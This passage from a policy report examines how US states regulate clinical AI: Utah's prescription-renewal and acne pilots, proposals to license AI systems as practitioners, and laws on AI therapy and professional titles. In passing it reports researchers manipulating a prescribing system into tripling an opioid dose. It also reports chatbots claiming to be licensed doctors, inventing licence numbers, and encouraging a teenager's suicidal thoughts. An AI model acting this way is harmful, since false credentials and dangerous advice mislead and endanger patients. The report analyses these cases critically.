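The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone don't show that a system is safe to use independently. It asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent researchers had provided evidence on whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others.

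Eric Bressman, the physician who compared Utah's waiver to a medical licence, argued in *Health Affairs* that AI systems need common standards for deciding when they are ready to practise. He proposed a licensing framework, an idea that some state legislators have taken up in bills. According to TechTarget, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted tool and the new version gets less scrutiny than the original.

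### Federal law

Utah can't waive federal law. In an article about the acne pilot in ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether prescribing software is a medical device that needs FDA authorization before anyone sells it, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all.

Utah's agreements leave federal permits to the company. The AI office says that the pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority and that every prescription is issued under a licensed physician's name. That may help with the second question, but it doesn't settle whether the software is a device. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots can therefore continue for now, but the agency has not found the software safe and could later change its mind.

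### What the state changed

The state changed the pilot rather than suspending it. It set up a working group with the medical board, and the board now comments on proposals before the office approves them. The office also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, which is a lot of work for a board that spends much of its meeting time on doctors on probation. The office has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data and will have outside evaluators vet new proposals.

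The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs. It later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

The May memo proposed extra checks for other drugs. Before renewing a common anticoagulant, the software would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would see a physician at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salt balance, Doctronic would need a recent blood test on file.

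The office also considered whether to require access to each patient's medical records, which might show failing kidneys or a recent pregnancy that the patient hadn't mentioned. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they declined. It argued partly that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. That is hard to reconcile with the requirement, in the same memo, for laboratory results before the software renews certain drugs on that list. The office's argument about access to care is stronger. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people who most need another way to renew a prescription.

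The memo partly supports Mello's concern about accountability. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. With renewals at $4 each, the cap would nearly always have been $200. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

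### The autumn 2026 pilots

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October on three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or drugs without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, as Doctronic does and Legion Health has permission to do. Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Nolla Health had started treating acne by early October, but August AI and Expect Fitness had not yet begun their services.

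Nolla's system has a harder task than Doctronic's because no clinician has diagnosed the patient first. To compensate, the state defined its role narrowly. The software works from facial images and structured clinical data, and can choose only among preapproved topical treatments. It may not treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. These limits make its work more like diabetic eye screening than general practice, although it still has to recognise when a spot isn't acne.

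ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the software prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. In the office's general description of such pilots, two physicians approve each early prescription, but the later reviews can be weekly and then monthly.

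This general description requires at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians before a system can move to the next stage, whereas the Doctronic contract lists what to measure without setting a pass mark. The system must also have caught every "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. Doctronic's results would fail the 95 per cent test if the office counted only agreement with the first reviewer but pass if it counted agreement with either reviewer, so the office needs to specify which measure it means.

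Utah also used some of what it had learned from Doctronic in the new contract. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and provides for outside auditors. Under the office's rules for such pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

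If none of 100 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. With 600 patients, the limit would be 0.5 per cent. Those limits would be alarming for anticoagulants but are easier to accept for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm. The office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is sensible when the trials are this small. Six hundred patients should be enough to show whether physicians usually agree with the software's choice of cream, but they are too few to show how often it mistakes a skin cancer for a pimple.

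Nolla's pilot is due to run until 5 October 2027. Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician approved every renewal. Its original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office had said that any continuation would need a new decision.

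## Proposals to license AI systems as practitioners

A waiver like Utah's expires, so a state that wants AI systems to keep treating patients eventually needs a permanent rule. Several researchers and the Cicero Institute have proposed licensing the systems, or the companies that run them, much as states license nurse practitioners. Their proposals all begin by criticizing the existing federal route, which treats medical software as a device.

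### What device approval covers

A company that wants to sell medical software in the United States asks the FDA for permission to market it for a stated function and patient group. The FDA has referred to an international scheme that ranks such software by how directly its output affects care and how serious the patient's condition is. Morrell and colleagues note that once the product is on sale, an incident report can take several months to process.

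Device clearance suits software that reads retinal photographs, because its job is the same for every patient and doesn't change over time. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) report in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A language model has no single function to list on the application, since the same model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's message. It may also have more than one maker. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that one company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins. If the combination gets a dose wrong, it isn't clear which of them the regulator should hold responsible.

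An opinion piece in STAT News (2026) calls device approval "structurally unfit" for autonomous clinical AI, because it was designed for products that don't change. That seems too strong for the systems that prescribe today. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions and Nolla's treats acne, both within narrow written roles that a device reviewer could test. But nobody knows how such a review would go. *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* (PYMNTS, July 2026) reported that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot.

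Device approval also doesn't authorise an AI system to practise medicine, because it only lets a company sell a product, and the states decide who may practise. Approval is evidence of competence, but even with better testing the system would still need separate authority.

### Nurse practitioner rules applied to software

In 2022 Morrell and colleagues adapted the three kinds of state law on nurse practitioners into a proposal that the FDA decide how closely doctors must oversee each autonomous product. By default, software for non-serious conditions could work without a doctor. Software for serious conditions would need at least a "collaborative protocol", a written agreement like the one a nurse practitioner signs. Software for critical conditions would need a "supervisory protocol", under which a doctor reviews every decision before it takes effect. The FDA could require less oversight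 if the evidence was good, and more if the product's training data didn't resemble its patients.

A collaborative protocol would list which of the product's functions are switched on and how the doctor would check them. For software that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics, the doctor might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. The doctor would have to work at the practice that uses the product, specialise in the same field and have training in overseeing it. If problems arose, a regulator could cancel the protocol and even bar the doctor from signing another.

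Morrell and colleagues suggest that state medical boards could do this, though they aren't sure the boards would want to. Medicare could also refuse to pay for a product used outside its protocol, and a doctor who billed for it anyway might be liable for fraud.

The proposal gives oversight to someone who knows the patients, but it assumes that nearly every autonomous product will operate where a doctor is available. It would therefore leave out the places with the worst shortages of doctors, which later proposals use as their main example.

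### Examinations and a residency

Bressman and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2022 proposal, would license generative AI more the way a state licenses a person. The system would first take "AI national board examinations" in the skills it needs. It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, which they call a residency. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.

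Each hospital would grant its own privileges within that list, as it does for surgeons, and could switch the system off if its results fell below a set threshold. Every year the system would be retested with updated tests, and its clinical results would be reported to a board. The board could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and a public database would record these actions. Ideally, Bressman and colleagues would create a federal board to do this work. They also describe dividing it between the FDA, which would test systems before launch so that developers don't have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards, which would handle discipline.

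In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the journal's editors Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment". They accept that a language model can have humanlike failings, such as gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgement, and that licensing would be more flexible than device approval. But they expect that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's dangers before launch. They also doubt that boards with the right expertise will be easy to find. Medical boards know much more about doctors who drink or overprescribe than about software.

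Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea further in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, 2026). They define autonomous clinical AI as agents that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how such an agent might be licensed to work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. It would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialist examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it would get a licence of a year or two for a defined scope in that setting, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone.

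Bergman argues that AI that only assists existing clinicians can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because each clinician can see only a limited number of additional patients. That is a good reason to want autonomous systems, but it is not evidence that they are safe. The clinic in his example also has no doctors to supervise the trial period. Doctors elsewhere could do it, but they would have to rely solely on the system's record of the visit.

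Under one proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states, but each state would still set the scope of practice and rules for supervision. A developer would therefore take only one examination, though its system might be allowed to renew a lisinopril prescription in one state and not in the next, as pharmacists are now.

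Two authors, Wachter and Emanuel, also disagree about whether the best care will come from doctors who use AI. Wachter expects that it will, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class", according to the JAMA essay that Khosla Ventures reposted. Emanuel co-wrote that essay, which takes the opposite view. Both can support licensing because it would test the systems whichever of them is right.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

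The Cicero Institute, founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It would create a new kind of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The provider would be a company, and its licence would state how autonomous its service may be. At the highest level, the service could diagnose and prescribe without a person reviewing each case, but it could not prescribe controlled substances.

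A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years. During that time the state could limit where it operates, how many patients it sees and which conditions it treats, and could require doctors to confirm a number of its decisions. To get a full licence, the company would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same field. If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. This automatic licence would last at most another 90 days.

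One exception weakens the limits on place and numbers. It would let the company treat any patient who consents and has a doctor's referral or attestation that they have, for example, several chronic diseases or can't see a clinician soon enough. These patients have the most to gain from extra care, but mistakes are also most dangerous for them, and a cap on patient numbers wouldn't protect them.

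The act makes it harder to restrict AI services than to allow them. A general rule that materially narrows what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board and written findings that it addresses a real risk to patients in the least restrictive way. The board would have nine members, made up of four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. The clinicians and the public member together would be one vote short of the six needed to approve a restriction.

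Cicero presents this as protection against professional turf wars, and the case of the North Carolina dentists shows why someone might want it. The requirement for findings also resembles what the Federal Trade Commission's staff recommended for limits on nurses. The two-thirds vote is harder to defend. A rule must already be based on evidence of a real risk and be the mildest that works, so the extra votes can only block rules that have passed both tests. The membership clause doesn't bar people who work for AI companies, so the act could replace one conflict of interest with another.

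The act also presumes that an AI service is allowed unless someone identifies a "specific, data-backed safety risk". This reverses the burden of proof in a sunrise review, where the profession that wants a wider scope must make the case for it. For rare harms, the necessary data might not exist until the service had treated tens of thousands of patients.

### What happened to the bills

In March 2026, legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced bills based on an earlier version of the act. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have created an 11-member board with power to grant and revoke licences. The board would have needed eight votes to narrow the scope of AI providers. Most other decisions would have needed only a majority of members present, so four votes could have been enough at a meeting with the minimum attendance of six.

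Iowa House lawmakers advanced the bill that month. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that only a lobbyist for Cicero spoke in its favour, while a group of independent physicians objected that no trained person would act as a safety check. The Idaho bill reached the House Business Committee, which listed it for 27 March, and BillTrack50's *ID H0945* (2026) records nothing after that. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group, marked the bill down for creating a new licensing programme. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that neither bill passed.

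Cicero has since revised its text. The version that Iowa and Idaho drew on had an independent board, whereas in the August version a state official makes licensing decisions and the board advises. The *Clinical AI Services Act* reproduces the August version as a draft for debate at ALEC, an organisation of state legislators that circulates model laws. More states may therefore see the bill.

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. This would settle one of the legal doubts about Utah's pilots, but it would also require FDA review, which the pilots have not had so far. David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day and had gone no further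 by the summer of 2026. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* lists no cosponsors. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Utah may legislate next. On 24 November 2026, its AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published draft language for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a licensed provider decides on it. Directive systems act before a provider reviews the case, but under an approved written protocol. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

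The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A doctor's review of a sample of renewals a month later would not meet that definition, so the company would be liable as a provider and have no protection from malpractice claims. Cicero's act, by contrast, caps the damages a company with a provisional licence can owe for harms such as pain and suffering, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse.

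The AMA opposes licensing AI systems as practitioners. In *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, its answer is "Not AI". Strictly, none of these proposals would make a system a physician, since Cicero proposes a new type of provider and Bressman and colleagues borrow partly from the rules for nurse practitioners. But the AMA's policy on assistive AI would rule out the higher levels of autonomy in all of them.

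### Many copies under one licence

A licence for an AI system would cover every copy of it, whereas a doctor's licence covers one person, who sees one patient at a time. Morrell and colleagues count this as an advantage because software can treat many patients in many places at once, but every copy also has the same faults.

Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 1,000 patients a year, and one patient in 1,000 takes a pair of drugs that are dangerous together. If 2 per cent of the doctors don't know about the danger, about 20 patients are harmed each year. Now suppose one AI system treats all million patients and has a 2 per cent chance of the same gap in its knowledge. The average number of patients harmed is still 20 a year, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A real system has many possible gaps and will certainly have some.

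The reply is that a shared fault is easier to find and fix. Someone would have to identify and retrain the 20 doctors one by one, while a single patch could correct the system everywhere. If somebody noticed the fault after a month, the system would have harmed about 83 patients instead of 1,000, and the average would fall below two a year. So the system could be far safer than the doctors, but only if someone can stop every copy quickly and checks for harm much more often than an annual report would.

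Copies of a system can also be deliberately misused in the same ways. PYMNTS reports that within weeks of Doctronic's launch, security researchers got its system to triple a patient's opioid dose. Utah's pilot doesn't allow opioids, but a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. A second company's system might not be an independent check either if both companies built on the same model.

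### Uneven skills

Medical examinations test only some of the skills a doctor needs, but they work reasonably well for people because those skills tend to come together. Someone who can answer hard questions about heart failure has usually spent years at medical school talking to patients, and can tell when a patient is confused. An AI system may answer the questions better than any candidate and still fail to ask a patient about breathlessness. In the British study of chatbots as advisers to the public, the models' exam scores poorly predicted how well people did with the models' help.

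Scoring above the human median is therefore a weaker qualification for a system than for a person. Defenders of the proposals can fairly answer that the examination is only the first step. The supervised period tests the system on real patients, and a narrow licence requires only the skills for the system's own tasks. Bressman and colleagues would test each competence separately, which also helps. But a few hundred supervised cases can reveal common weaknesses and still miss rare ones, as the arithmetic of Utah's pilots shows.

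Uneven skills are also a reason not to give an AI system a licence as general as a doctor's. Cicero's act comes closest of the proposals to granting such a licence, with a section titled "Universal Practice Authority". But it limits each company to uses that fit its system's tested performance and intended purpose, so the licence's breadth would depend largely on how precisely the company had to describe them.

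### Updates and retests

A doctor who passed an examination last year has much the same skills today, but a company can replace an AI system overnight. If a licensing board repeats its tests each January and the company changes the model in February, patients will spend most of the year using a system the board has not tested. The company that sells the service may not know that its supplier has changed the underlying model.

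Under the plan by Morrell and colleagues, the FDA would reconsider a product's level of oversight only if an unplanned change gave it a new intended use. An update that made the product worse at the same job would not trigger reconsideration. A licence limited to one version, like the certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest for AI agents, would close that gap. Regulators can also approve some kinds of change in advance.

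Software is clearly easier to retest than a doctor, who cannot see the same 10,000 patients again after a training course. A regulator can give each new version of an AI system 10,000 old cases overnight, then change one detail, such as making the patient pregnant, and check whether the answer changes as it should. Morrell and colleagues mention a proposal by Boris Babic and others for continuous monitoring of this kind, including simulated checks with altered data and deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

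Companies can also keep complete records. Cicero's act would require a company to save every version of its system for two years, including its instructions and decision logic, so that an auditor could replay a patient's visit. But it exempts components the company can't access, such as general-purpose language models from other suppliers. For many services, the language model is the part an auditor would most want to replay. The records also can't show what happened to the patient after the visit.

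### Who has something to lose

The threat of losing their livelihood may make doctors careful, but it doesn't apply to AI systems. *The Guessing Machine*, an essay about Google's AMIE, argues that AMIE is not allowed to practise because nobody knows whom to blame when it is wrong. *The Autonomous AI Physician* (Duffourc and Giovanniello, 2024) notes that the law on medical practice and malpractice was not written for nonhuman doctors.

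Revoking a system's licence would still protect patients by taking it out of use. The proposals aim deterrence at people and companies. Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and the developer liable as the system becomes more autonomous. This is sensible as long as the clinician can supervise properly. A doctor with ten seconds for each case cannot, and would be blamed for a system that someone else built and profits from.

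Cicero's act holds the company responsible, requiring it to carry malpractice insurance, name an official responsible for compliance and appoint a doctor as medical director. But neither role by itself counts as practising medicine on the system's patients, so the director's licence may not be at risk when the system makes a mistake. The insurance may also be too small. The act gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example, though the amount is meant to reflect how many patients the company treats. If a single fault harmed 1,000 people, $3 million would come to $3,000 each.

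A regulator may also hesitate to revoke a licence on which 200,000 patients depend. When a board suspends one doctor, her colleagues can usually take over her patients. Cicero addresses part of this problem by requiring each company to have a closure plan that transfers all patient data within 72 hours. The patients would still need care, so a state would have to arrange it elsewhere before it could credibly threaten to withdraw a large provider's licence.

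### What a licence certifies if judgement is cheap

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, questions whether licensing makes sense once AI can produce competent-looking judgement at almost no cost. Licensing bodies certify human judgement, which used to be scarce. The law still requires a doctor's signature on a prescription, but a model may have produced most of the judgement behind it, and Lovén argues that licensing rules have no way to describe what the signature means in that case. Patients may also keep paying a price set by the limited number of licensed people, even though the work has become cheap.

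Lovén would consider narrower credentials. One kind could certify a particular way of working with AI, much as a pilot needs a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another could make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they weren't careless. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't work out either idea for medicine. Strict liability might lead doctors to refuse to sign, or to charge so much for the risk that the savings disappeared.

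The argument is strongest against a licence that works mainly as a sign of expertise. Plausible medical advice is now easy to produce, so sounding like a doctor is weak evidence of expertise. But Lovén also says that verified information becomes scarcer as plausible output becomes easier to produce, which makes independent testing more valuable. A licence also determines who may act and who pays for mistakes. A model can apply the lisinopril guideline for almost nothing, but someone still has to find out whether the patient is pregnant and compensate her if she is harmed because nobody asked.

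## Laws that reserve professional titles and tasks for people

No bill to license AI systems as practitioners has become law, but states have passed many laws that reserve professional work or titles for people. Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health*, searched all 50 states' bills from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI in mental health. Eleven states had enacted 20 of them. Only six of the 143 restricted AI systems from posing as licensed clinicians, and most of the enacted laws touched on mental health only incidentally. Several newer laws address mental health directly.

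### Bans on a task

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public there, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), these professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or engage with clients in "any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also prepare notes, though clients must consent in writing before it works on a recorded session. A therapist could therefore have software write up a session, but she probably couldn't have it message the client later to ask how the breathing exercises were going.

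Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, mainly targets the companies that supply AI software. They may not claim that a chatbot is a mental health provider, or offer a system specifically programmed to do what "would constitute the practice of professional mental or behavioral health care" if a person did it. The law also keeps AI from doing the work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers (Aldhalimi, 2026, *Governing AI for Mental Health*). Clinicians may still use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and records.

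*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois and Nevada alongside Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but the rules it calls bans are quite different. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), Colorado and Maine restrict what licensed therapists may delegate to AI, much as Illinois does. Vermont gives therapists more freedom, provided they stay within their scope of practice and approve the services themselves. It also lets a company offer AI therapy without a professional in a study that an ethics board oversees. That exception is sensible, because a state that forbids every use will have trouble finding out whether the ban was necessary.

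### Rules about titles and impressions

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, restricts the wording a company may use but not the tasks its AI system may perform. The company may not use any term, letter or phrase in the system or its advertising that implies a licensed person is providing the care or advice. An app that signs its messages "Dr Lee, MD" breaks the rule, but an app that gives the same advice as "your health helper" probably doesn't.

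Oregon reserves nursing titles, including "registered nurse" and "nurse practitioner", for humans. Six of the chatbot laws states passed in 2026 prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. But Manatt Health found that, by late July, no state had passed any of that year's broader bills, which would have covered every licensed health profession.

Rules that bar chatbots from claiming to hold a professional licence are easy to defend, because nobody loses help when a chatbot stops making that claim. Someone who mistakes software for a psychiatrist may not look for further help, much like the English patients who mistook physician associates for doctors.

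### Conditions on professionals and products

Texas Senate Bill 1188 lets a practitioner use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if she tells her patients, stays within the scope of her licence and reviews the AI's records according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. The protection depends on that review, which clinicians in the Boston study of AMIE didn't always get the chance to do.

Utah and New York regulate the chatbots themselves. In Utah, mental health chatbots must disclose that they aren't human, and companies may not sell identifiable health data. New York requires AI companions to repeat a similar notice every three hours and refer suicidal users to help.

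| Law | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health for companies; licensing boards for clinicians | Up to $15,000 per violation for companies; professional discipline for clinicians |
| California AB 489 | The licensing board for the profession concerned | Existing penalties for misusing a title, with each use a separate violation |
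| Texas SB 1188 | Attorney general; licensing agencies for repeated violations | $5,000 if negligent, $25,000 if knowing, more for exploiting patient data |
| Utah HB 452 | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York companion law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 per day |

A $10,000 fine would hurt a therapist but matter little to a large AI company, unless the state counted every conversation as a violation. Aldhalimi also doubts that licensing boards have the technical expertise to judge whether a clinician's use of AI broke the law, so enforcement may be uneven.

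### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Brown points out in *No AI Law, No Problem* that Pennsylvania went to court under its existing medical practice act, without any new AI law, on the view that licensing laws apply to AI tools as they do to people.

Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters that others can talk to. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a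 Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to be licensed in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid medical licence number. By 17 April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The state sued on 1 May. Under its Medical Practice Act, no one may practise medicine or "attempt to offer to practice" it without a licence, and a court can order violators to stop without proof that anyone was injured. In its petition, the state argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. The Shapiro Administration is seeking a preliminary injunction. It has also set up a 12-member task force and a way for the public to report chatbots.

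Character.AI responded that its characters are fictional, that users create them and that every chat carries a disclaimer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). A user may well have written Emilie's description, but the company's model probably made up the licence number. The model gave that number to someone who had just described symptoms of depression and asked directly about its credentials. A general notice that characters are fictional is a weak remedy in that situation.

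White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, found the same problem on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie. The characters tested all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. In some of these tests, the reporter had written the description that created the doctor. A person who does that knows the doctor is invented, but someone who finds Emilie through a search may not.

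No court had ruled on Pennsylvania's case by late July, and in October the company filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits but generally not a state's lawsuit to enforce its safety laws, so the case can probably continue. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had asked for protections in any sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general want the buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

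On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). An order against the old company might not bind the new owner, so the terms of the sale could matter more to future users than the outcome of the lawsuit.

### What the laws miss

Illinois left physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so, as Aldhalimi points out, a psychologist would face greater liability than a psychiatrist for using the same tool with the same patient. Nevada's law, by contrast, covers psychiatrists.

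Illinois also makes no exception for tools that the FDA has authorised. That may matter more as the agency clears conversational software for patients. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for a product that adjusts drug doses within limits set by the patient's clinician. Manatt Health calls it the first cleared product to use a patient-facing language model, though PYMNTS reported a month later that the FDA had authorised no AI chatbot. An equivalent product for therapy would still be illegal in Illinois if no licensed professional conducted the sessions.

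Companies may be able to avoid a therapy ban by relabeling their products. Shumate and colleagues note that products sold for "wellness" often escape the federal rules for medical technology. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company could delete the word "therapy" from its app without changing the conversations. A court might not accept this, but it could rule on the matter only if someone brought a case.

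General assistants are even harder to cover. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida man's suit alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that the advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. A title rule wouldn't prevent such advice, and neither would Nevada's ban, which covers only mental health care and systems built to provide it. A state could forbid general assistants to discuss symptoms, but people would lose much harmless information. It could instead restrict telling people their diagnosis, as Ontario does, but that would require judging conversations one by one.

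### Chatbots and the practice of law

US states also forbid unlicensed people to practise law, and courts have begun to hear claims that chatbots break this rule. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued it for practising law without a licence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm hadn't shown that it had lost any clients because of DoNotPay. Pennsylvania's medical board doesn't face that obstacle, because its statute doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

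The Federal Trade Commission had more success by challenging DoNotPay's advertising. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a lawyer. The order works much like a title rule, because the company can still sell the service as long as it describes the service honestly.

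A suit filed in Chicago in March 2026 is more directly about the task. The US arm of the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer says this cost it time and legal fees. Rules on unauthorised practice are supposed to protect clients from bad advice, so they fit this complaint awkwardly, because the insurer was the user's opponent and the user may have got the help she wanted.

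Anyone in England may give general legal advice, but conducting litigation is a reserved activity, so a company that runs court claims for clients needs authorisation. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and their firms, authorised Garfield AI as a law firm. Its AI service helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court.

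The regulator approved Garfield's system for a narrow role. It can't propose case law, which language models are prone to invent, and it needs the client's approval before it takes a step. Named solicitors are accountable for what it produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance.

The licence for Garfield belongs to a firm with solicitors in it, so the regulator didn't have to decide whether software can be a lawyer. The arrangement also suits the work, because most of the facts are in an invoice and some letters, and insurance can repay money lost through a mistake. Neither is true of a conversation with a depressed teenager, so Garfield is a better model for routine paperwork than for therapy.

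### Whom a ban helps and whom it leaves without help

People who look for therapy are often young or unwell, and may struggle to notice poor advice. Shumate and colleagues cite a test in which AI tools produced harmful information about eating disorders in 74 of 180 responses, including advice to hide uneaten food from parents. A 2024 lawsuit alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy's suicidal thoughts before he died by suicide. A therapist who encouraged such thoughts could lose her licence. The company later stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18. The attorneys general objected that this was voluntary and that a new owner could reverse it, a problem that a ban would at least avoid.

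But a ban doesn't meet the need for care. Aldhalimi reports that about 40 per cent of US adolescents who need mental health care get no treatment. In a survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults, 13 per cent had used generative AI for mental health advice, and 93 per cent of those users found it helpful. The second figure is based on only about 140 people, and users may like advice that does them no good, but they evidently want help of this kind.

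Many of them would probably turn to a general assistant, which can still discuss depression as long as nobody presents it as therapy. The ban would then most affect purpose-built products, including any that clinicians had helped design and test. For adults with no other source of help, it seems better to forbid false credentials, require referrals in a crisis and allow supervised studies, as Vermont does. A stricter rule is easier to justify for children, who are less able to judge the advice, but it would need to cover general assistants to do much good.

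### Who pays for harm

Civil penalties go to the state, so an injured person must still sue for compensation. If a licensed professional used the AI, as Illinois and Texas allow within limits, the obvious defendant is the professional, whose malpractice insurance would normally pay, giving the patient a realistic chance of compensation. This can be hard on clinicians, who, Aldhalimi notes, often don't choose the AI in their hospital's records system and may not know it is there. A California bill, AB 2575, would stop AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the system. A Missouri bill would instead extend malpractice to clinicians who rely too heavily on AI.

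When someone uses a chatbot at home, there is no clinician to sue. The user has to show that the company was negligent or that its product was defective, and a title rule or therapy ban doesn't guarantee compensation. Utah gives companies a defence if they adopted its safety protocols. Louisiana legislators considered strict liability, under which a company would pay for injuries even if it had been careful, but the bill died. By late July 2026, states had introduced about 20 bills that year on liability for AI tools and passed none of them, according to Manatt Health.

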